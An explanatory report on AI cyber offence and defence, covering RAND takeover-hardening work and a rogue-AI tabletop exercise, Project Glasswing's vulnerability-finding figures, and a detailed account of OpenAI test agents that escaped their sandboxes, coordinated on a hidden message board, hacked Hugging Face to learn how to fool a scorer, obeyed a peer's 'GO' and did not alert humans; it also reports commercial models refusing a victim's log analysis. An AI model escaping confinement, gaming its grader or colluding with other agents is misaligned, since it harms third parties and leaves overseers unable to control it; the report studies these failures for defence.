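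Another RAND paper proposed protecting critical systems so well that an attacker's intelligence would hardly matter, through measures such as isolation from networks, encryption and rules requiring several people to approve an action. As with Drexler's AI reviewers, extra approvers add little protection if the same trick would fool them all. In *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, Otto welcomed the approach because it would work against anyone's AI, including open-weight models. But he objected that human attackers had already defeated several of these safeguards. Stuxnet, for example, reached computers with no internet connection. He also doubted that anyone could protect every weapon, power station, water supply and self-driving car in time.

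### Who may break into someone else's computer?

An aligned AI has a legal handicap that a rogue doesn't, according to *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. A defensive AI acts for people or companies that must obey the law and can be held liable. A rogue is free to break into any server it can, pay helpers with stolen money and blackmail officials. A hunter-killer AI also has to enter other people's computers, and doing so without permission is a crime in most countries.

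A lawful defender has some compensating advantages, including money, public credibility and the authorities' cooperation. It can also ask owners for permission to enter their computers. A cloud company can search its own machines, and a business that has lost control of an AI has good reason to want help. Permission is harder to get from owners who think their AI is harmless or want it to take power, and a hunter-killer AI may not have time to contact thousands of owners whose computers the rogue AI has hijacked.

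Otto and SammyDMartin compared five legal forms that a defensive AI could take.

| Form | Where it could act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | On its clients' systems | Few legal options elsewhere |
| Police force | Within one country, after a crime | Can't stop a rogue abroad, or one that gains power legally |
| Army | Abroad, under the law of war | Other states may see an act of war |
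| Security service | Secretly, at home or abroad | Discovery could cause escalation |
| Sovereign, with the functions of a state | Wherever its constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

Vermeer's hunter would have to work in many countries at once, which no national police force is allowed to do. An army or security service could launch it, but a foreign government would find an American program deleting software on its citizens' computers. The foreign government might reasonably treat the hunter as hostile, even if it were perfectly loyal to Washington.

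Within one country, courts can authorise something similar. In April 2021 the FBI announced that, with a judge's permission, it had removed malicious code from hundreds of American computers without first asking their owners. Hackers had been exploiting the underlying security flaws since January. The FBI knew which code to look for, and the code did not move to another computer during the removal.

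American legislators have proposed letting the government act faster against AI developers. A bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*, from Katie Couric Media, lists triggers that include ten deaths or more than $100 million in economic damage. The bill was not yet law when TechRepublic covered it in *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*.

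An order telling a developer to shut down a model doesn't stop copies on computers that the developer doesn't run. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models might copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that researchers have already caught them trying all three.

Legislators could save time by deciding in advance when a hunter may enter a computer and letting a court review each entry afterwards. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its own systems. When its monitor flags a dangerous agent, staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios. Pausing by default suits a company's own agents, because the company can restart one that it paused by mistake. Deleting software from a foreign hospital may be irreversible, so there is a stronger case for requiring human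 approval, even though that is difficult at machine speed, as Britain's planned Cyber Shield also shows.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also studied how officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour session, participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts. Eleven of the officials took part in the last session.

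In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

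The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Blaming China for a rogue AI's attack could start a conflict with the government whose help mattered most, and a capable rogue AI would have a reason to plant evidence implicating China.

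Participants therefore asked for a way to identify attackers quickly. In the scenario, they learn the attacker's identity after a week, which is long enough for a program that doubles every day to grow from one copy to 128. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents moved around the internet unchecked for four days, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

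Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Participants would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A hunter-killer AI is not one of these measures, because sending one into Chinese computers before knowing who was responsible could turn a potential partner into an enemy.

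Participants in every session wanted to strike back once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI, but they did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible after the agents had spread so far. Smith and colleagues had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise is better evidence of what officials would need than of their chances of winning.

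Much of what the participants needed was ordinary preparation. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure or of how to disconnect it safely, and private companies, some of them foreign, owned or made many of the machines they wanted to switch off. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to Beijing. In one session, participants realised that the rogue AI had probably compromised the telephones and networks they would use to coordinate their response. They disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

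In every session, at least some participants expected defence against AI-enabled attacks to require AI. But participants still had to judge who had attacked, which governments to trust and which services people could do without. They suggested that the government develop rules of engagement for rogue AI before a crisis. Such rules could settle, for example, whether a hunter-killer AI may delete a suspected copy from a hospital's server before anyone has reached the hospital.

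## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the strongest model first

A rogue AI that spreads by hacking needs unpatched software flaws. Fixing them in advance would leave a hunter-killer AI with less to do, and it raises none of the legal problems of entering a stranger's computer. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a model better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a model as good.

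The ten-flaw illustration from the section on Buterin shows why this might work. When both sides found half the flaws, the attacker had a 94 per cent chance of finding a way in. If the defender still finds half but the attacker finds only one in ten, that chance falls to 40 per cent. If the defender's rate rises to 99 per cent while the attacker's stays at one in ten, it falls to 1 per cent. A head start lets defenders get through the dangerous middle period while attackers' tools are weak, provided they fix the flaws they find before the attackers catch up.

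### The contest that came first

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already tested whether AI could repair flaws as well as find them. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help on 54 million lines of real software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together the systems found 86 per cent of the planted flaws (54) and patched 68 per cent (43), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

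The contest left out the slow parts of finding and fixing flaws. The organisers knew where the planted flaws were, no volunteer had to accept a patch, and no hospital had to install one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch software, according to an official at the health research agency that co-funded the contest.

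### Who got the model

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received Claude Mythos Preview, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

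By then the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed these abilities to its skill at coding and reasoning, which fits the symmetry thesis from the previous section.

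Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) blamed journalists for repeating the company's publicity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some evidence against his view, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. But Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, and that they fall short mainly on the most sophisticated ones and on exploiting them. The better those public models are, the smaller the advantage Glasswing's members had.

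In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, CyberScoop reported. In October it moved existing members to the most permissive of three access levels for vetted security teams. In a test of cyberattack skills, its safeguards blocked 46 of 50 tasks on the level meant for purely defensive work and none on the next level, which allows authorised practice attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

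A private company therefore decides who counts as a defender. In its launch announcement, the company also argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. People elsewhere benefit when software they share with a member gets patched, but they have no say in which software the members examine first.

### From a scan to a repaired machine

Anthropic (2026) tracks its own search of open-source software on a public dashboard. A finding goes through five stages, and the figures are those for 2 November 2026:

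1. Claude models scan a project's code and list suspected flaws. They had produced 37,966 candidates.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is. The firms had checked 6,376 candidates and found 94.2 per cent of them real.
3. Anthropic or the firm reports the flaw privately to the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. They had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, 3,225 of them without an outside check.
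4. The maintainers write and release a patch. They had done so for 629 flaws.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs the patch. The dashboard has no figure for this, and it warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

People who find a software flaw conventionally keep it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. Anthropic plans to cut the period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period gives attackers less time to find the same flaw before users learn of it, but gives maintainers less time to fix it.

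Secrecy makes the programme hard to check, and Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was simply asking for trust. Part of the company's answer is a public ledger containing a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the original text but would change if anyone altered that text. When the secrecy period ends, outsiders can confirm that the published finding matches the original record. Until then, the ledger shows at most a finding's status, dates and severity ratings, so outsiders can't tell which project has the flaw or check whether the ratings are right.

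### Totals that count different things

The figures in the news cover separate groups of flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May. Most were in the partners' own products.

In Anthropic's own search of open-source software, the model rated 6,202 candidate flaws as serious, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real, but only 62.4 per cent to be both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Anthropic said the number was low because most of the 90 days had yet to run, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more work than they could handle.

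The largest total came in October, when Anthropic said that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July and that open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Anthropic based the larger number on a survey of some of its partners and thought the true impact was at least five times as great. The survey total counts flaws that partners verified, whether or not they repaired them.

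| When | Where the flaws were | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Partners' software | Serious flaws found | Over 10,000 |
| May | Open-source projects | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| May | Open-source projects | Serious flaws patched | 75 |
| April to July | Partners' software | Verified flaws of any severity, from a survey | At least 129,000 |
| November | Open-source projects | Candidates, most of them unchecked | 37,966 |
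| November | Open-source projects | Flaws patched, on the dashboard | 629 |
| November | Open-source projects | Ledger entries marked "fixed" | 217 |

Critics focused on the number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the 217 fixes with the 37,966 candidates and called the result "a staggering failure". By its count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since early September. In the trade press, Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) presented the number of fixes as a verdict on the whole project.

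KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German technology site, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard. The figure of 217 counts only ledger entries marked "fixed", but maintainers had patched 629. More importantly, neither number includes the vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. KIberblick also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post by advertising its products.

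VulnCheck seems to have misread another figure, taking a jump in "duplicates" from 2 to 1,670 as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own.

Even with these corrections, maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That is no better than the 14 per cent in May, although the May figure covers only serious flaws. The partners may have done much better, but outsiders can't confirm this from the published totals.

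### Companies with staff and projects with volunteers

While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

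Some of those volunteers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By November the 680 projects had received about seven and a half reports each. A maintainer who handled them one at a time at that pace would need about 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90-day secrecy period. Maintainers also receive reports from many other people using AI.

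Wrong reports also take time to check. In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, which much other software uses to transfer data, spent hours on five findings reported to him as "confirmed". Only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl published, VulnCheck says the project rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. In October, curl stopped taking private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them publicly.

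KIberblick suggests that maintainers fix more flaws when reports are carefully checked. Its small scanning service has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, verifying each one first, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent. The service averages about eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average. KIberblick has a service to promote, and 15 projects is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the number of reports isn't the whole problem.

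Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it didn't have enough people to validate its findings. Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports that no human has reviewed to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Those projects will get help faster, but overloaded projects will still have to wait for a human reviewer.

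AI could also write more of the patches. DARPA's finalists needed 45 minutes, while the maintainers needed two weeks. But AI-written patches can introduce new security risks, as The Hacker News noted, citing research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode. A misaligned model could add a flaw on purpose while fixing another. Human review is slow, but it is one of the few checks against such sabotage, and a project that drops it to save time has to trust the model.

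### When finding more makes things worse

The ten-flaw illustration assumed that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Suppose instead that it repairs only a share *q* of them. Both sides still find each flaw with probability *p*, so the chance that the defender has closed a given flaw is *pq*. The attacker can use the flaw if it finds it and the defender has not closed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *pq*). With ten flaws, the attacker's chance of having at least one way in is

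1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *pq*))¹⁰

| Share of found flaws that the defender repairs (*q*) | Each side finds 10% of flaws | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 96% | 68% |
| 1 | 61% | 94% | 9% |

When the defender repairs a tenth of what it finds, near-perfect search on both sides makes a break-in almost certain. If *q* is below one half, *p*(1 − *pq*) rises throughout as *p* goes from 0 to 1. So if a defender repairs less than half of what it finds, every improvement in search that the attacker shares makes a break-in more likely. Even a defender that repairs nine-tenths of what it finds is slightly worse off when both sides have excellent tools than when both have poor ones.

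DARPA's finalists together found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and patched about 80 per cent of those. If software had ten such flaws, an attacker searching independently with the same tools would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that was unpatched. The 12 per cent patch rate for Anthropic's open-source reports is far below one half, though it will rise as maintainers work through the backlog. It is also an average over hundreds of projects, some of which repair everything promptly.

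The illustration doesn't distinguish between flaws, but maintainers can first repair those that let an attacker take over a machine. Defenders can also limit the damage from flaws they haven't repaired. Anthropic's May update recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs, because these measures don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

### How long the head start lasts

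Anthropic can control who uses Mythos Preview, but it can't stop other developers from building something similar. The most important rivals are open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw after release.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports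 that it performed comparably to that model, which dates from June.

Glasswing's own head start was probably a little shorter than Epoch AI's estimate. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, judged in October that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the original Mythos. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month by then, so the head start lasted roughly five months from the April launch.

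Five months is long enough for Mozilla to repair its browser and send the update to most users, but much too short for the average healthcare organisation. One that takes 491 days to install a patch will finish nine or ten months after open-weight models catch up, even on Epoch AI's estimate and even if the patch was ready on the first day. As early as June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that there was little point in still debating restrictions on Mythos. He was close to right about hospitals, but the restriction still helped organisations that could act within weeks.

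Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Projects such as Firefox may publish corrected code before the update reaches users, which gives attackers time to study the change. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and a victim only had to visit a malicious website. Publishing a fix therefore puts users at risk until they install it, and attackers don't need the strongest model to exploit the delay.

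Each time a developer gives defenders a stronger model first, they get a new head start on attackers. But each new model also finds flaws that the previous one missed, adding to a backlog that maintainers were already struggling to clear. Delaying the public release by another month would give maintainers more time, but it would put the developer at some disadvantage because competitors may not wait.

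### Have attacks risen?

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an increase in reported hacks in the autumn of 2026, a wave of critical disclosures that people were calling "Black October", and strain on the specialists who respond to break-ins. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model. He expected that attacks would have increased faster, but without a sudden jump in danger. At the end of October he still largely held that view, though he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

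The number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of attacks, because it also rises when defenders search successfully. VulnCheck looked at exploitation instead. Of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credited to Anthropic, it knew of only two that attackers had exploited. That is reassuring about those 442, but many of them already had patches when they became public. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers found with their own AI, and attacks that nobody noticed. The available evidence fits Lambert's description of an acceleration, but it can't show how much worse the autumn would have been without Glasswing.

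### Loopholes outside software

Schneier thinks software is only the first place this will happen. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), an essay published in November, he argues that tax codes, financial regulations and political procedures are also sets of rules with flaws in them. A tax loophole is a vulnerability that a tax avoidance scheme exploits. He defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted, and he expects AI to find hacks in every system of rules.

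Schneier distinguishes two dangers. Someone could give an AI the world's tax codes and ask it for profitable loopholes. Or an AI could exploit a loophole unasked, because nobody told it not to. He considers the second worse because people might never find out. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests and escaped detection for years. An AI asked to design an engine that performs well and passes emissions tests might arrive at the same trick, and its programmers might be pleased with the result.

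An aligned AI could search a draft law for loopholes before a parliament passes it, much as Mythos searches code. Loopholes would be harder to fix than software flaws, though. Mozilla can close a hole in Firefox on its own, and hardly any users want it left open. A tax loophole makes money for people who can hire lobbyists to defend it, and closing it may take a majority in parliament.

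## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: AI agents on both sides

Project Glasswing gave defenders time to repair their software before an attack. Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, had no warning before AI agents broke into its servers on 11 July 2026. Its staff used AI to detect the intrusion and work out what the agents had done. At the time, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

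### How a test became a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Most of the agents behind the intrusion ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

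Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages, and agents found they could use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Some guessed that Hugging Face stored material about the test. They got into its servers using login credentials that anyone could find online and flaws the company didn't know about. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took under 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrator-level access to several server clusters.

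| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 11 July | They begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the intruder reached its data |
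| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own network |
| 20 July | The two companies compare notes and find that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible |

For a week after shutting the agents out, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, like the officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. It could see that the attacker was an autonomous system. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight one with no restrictions, but neither guess was right. People at the two companies traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them.

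### What the AI did and what people did

A large online service produces far more security signals than its staff can read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model for triage, which means separating real warnings from everyday noise. The connection between several of these signals revealed the intrusion.

Despite the alarm, Hugging Face did not cut off the agents until Monday, though they had broken in on Saturday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that, by the company's later account, nobody escalated the alerts or connected them during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

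AI made more difference to the investigation. Hugging Face's analysis agents used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would usually have needed. An analyst who needed 30 seconds to read and classify each event would take about 142 hours, or nearly 18 working days, to go through the log once. noze counts 7,677 actions by the attacker on 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. At 30 seconds per action, three analysts would have had to work around the clock to keep up.

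Hugging Face says its teams closed the flaws, rebuilt the machines that the agents had entered, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators, reported the attack to the police and warned users. A mistake in some of these steps could lock out customers or destroy evidence. The analysis agents only had to read, and staff could check their conclusions against the log. Hugging Face therefore needed to trust its AI much less than a government would have to trust Vermeer's hunter-killer AI, which would delete files on strangers' computers.

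Hugging Face also had some luck. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. Something unrelated to the defence had probably stopped them. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face cut off the rest, so its success on 13 July is weak evidence that it could have expelled the agents if they had all still been running.

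### When the models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. This meant sending large quantities of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face.

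In the opening section's inequality, *t* is the share of performance that a defender loses to safety measures. A refusal raises *t* to 1 for that task, so the defence achieves nothing on it, however much computing power the defender has. OpenAI's agents lost no performance to refusals, because OpenAI had removed the equivalent guardrails for the test.

The guardrails were working as designed. The log of a break-in contains the same commands as the break-in, so a model that sees only the text can't tell whether a victim wants to know what the commands did or an attacker wants to improve them. Training the model to give more weight to helping victims wouldn't solve this, because it still couldn't identify who was asking. An aligned AI can therefore fail the people it is meant to protect because it can't recognise them. A wrong refusal can do more harm during an attack, when a company may lose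 hours with an intruder on its servers, than in ordinary programming, where the user can usually rephrase the question.

Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company, which used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself. GLM-5.2 was useful because Hugging Face ran it on computers it controlled, so no provider could block its requests. That is not evidence that the model is loyal to anyone, and attackers can run it just as freely.

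Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other organisations to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it, but not all of them can afford to. One reader commenting on the company's announcement asked whether small organisations could analyse an attack like this without expensive hardware. Another replied that four small machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2, but no commenter described trying this during a real attack.

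### Letting defenders prove who they are

AI companies have responded by relaxing their guardrails for security teams they have vetted. OpenAI (2026) brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the intrusion. In October, Anthropic widened access for vetted teams, including Glasswing's members. Vetting provides the information the models lacked about who is asking, so they can answer questions from a vetted organisation that they would refuse from a stranger.

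Suppose that a provider receives 1,000 requests containing real attack commands, 950 from defenders and 50 from attackers. If its filter can't tell them apart, it must either refuse them all or answer the attackers too. If the provider has vetted the organisations behind 600 of the defenders' requests, it can answer those and refuse the other 400. That refuses all 50 requests from attackers, but also 350 from defenders, many of them probably from small organisations that never applied for vetting.

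Vetting also has to happen before the attack, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only afterwards. An intruder might steal a vetted account. OpenAI's agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private code and staff messaging system, and a key to an unrestricted model could have been among them. Some victims will be unwilling to send their stolen secrets to another company during a breach, even if that company's model would answer their questions.

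Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants to go further than vetting. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's business is built on sharing open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, although the lockout supports it. But access broad enough to reach every defender will also reach attackers, unless somebody checks who is getting it.

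### Why the agents attacked

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the METR and Redwood findings, reports that the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read the published paper about the test and expected an automated scorer to check whether they had found the flag by the intended method. They joined the attack hoping to learn from Hugging Face's servers how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

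This differs from OpenAI's first account, in which the models were looking for the solutions. METR's investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 to get solutions or records of other attempts. An AI classified these reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work closely. The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they had found the flag, so attacking another company did not raise their scores.

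OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's August review, traces the behaviour partly to training. Some agents had earned rewards for elaborate cheating, which made later cheating more likely, and some had learned to communicate through channels they weren't supposed to use. The test then gave them problems they couldn't solve and no good way to stop. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely.

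Agents also adopted goals from one another. One held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the post as authorisation. An agent that takes orders from anyone who sounds confident isn't usefully loyal to its developer, even if it started with the right instructions.

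Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical", and a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were "doing it".

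No agent tried to alert a human, though the investigators found between three and six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone. This is discouraging for Drexler's proposal that AI systems should watch and expose one another. But most of the agents were copies of one model reading the same messages, so they did not decide independently whether to report. If 1,200 agents had decided independently, each would have needed less than about a 1 in 1,700 chance of reporting for complete silence to be more likely than not. The agents also lacked an official channel for reports and a reward for using it, both of which developers could provide.

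The investigation had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at the days around the attack, and that they did not assess the agents' earlier training or OpenAI's safeguards. Three researchers spent six days at the company with about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to that model, and the investigators acknowledged that they would have had trouble noticing if it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained false records that agents had created while testing ways to deceive the scorer.

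### Alarms that nobody acted on

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It says the August version of the monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, the alert that led staff to the agents came eight days after the breach. This estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI improved them during its investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

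Someone would also have had to act on an earlier alert. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the shared package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had a new board running the next day.

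The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards makes pausing the default after the most severe alerts. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem, so an hour could pass before a pause. The agents averaged about 320 actions an hour on 11 July. A pause after an hour would still have interrupted this intrusion, which needed most of a day to spread, but a quicker attacker might finish in that time.

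OpenAI is therefore working on tools that would end a test if nobody responded to the alert. Its stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. People would set the conditions in advance and investigate afterwards, but they would no longer decide whether to stop the test.

### After the intrusion

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model and locked away its weights. It also paused some training of newer models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences.

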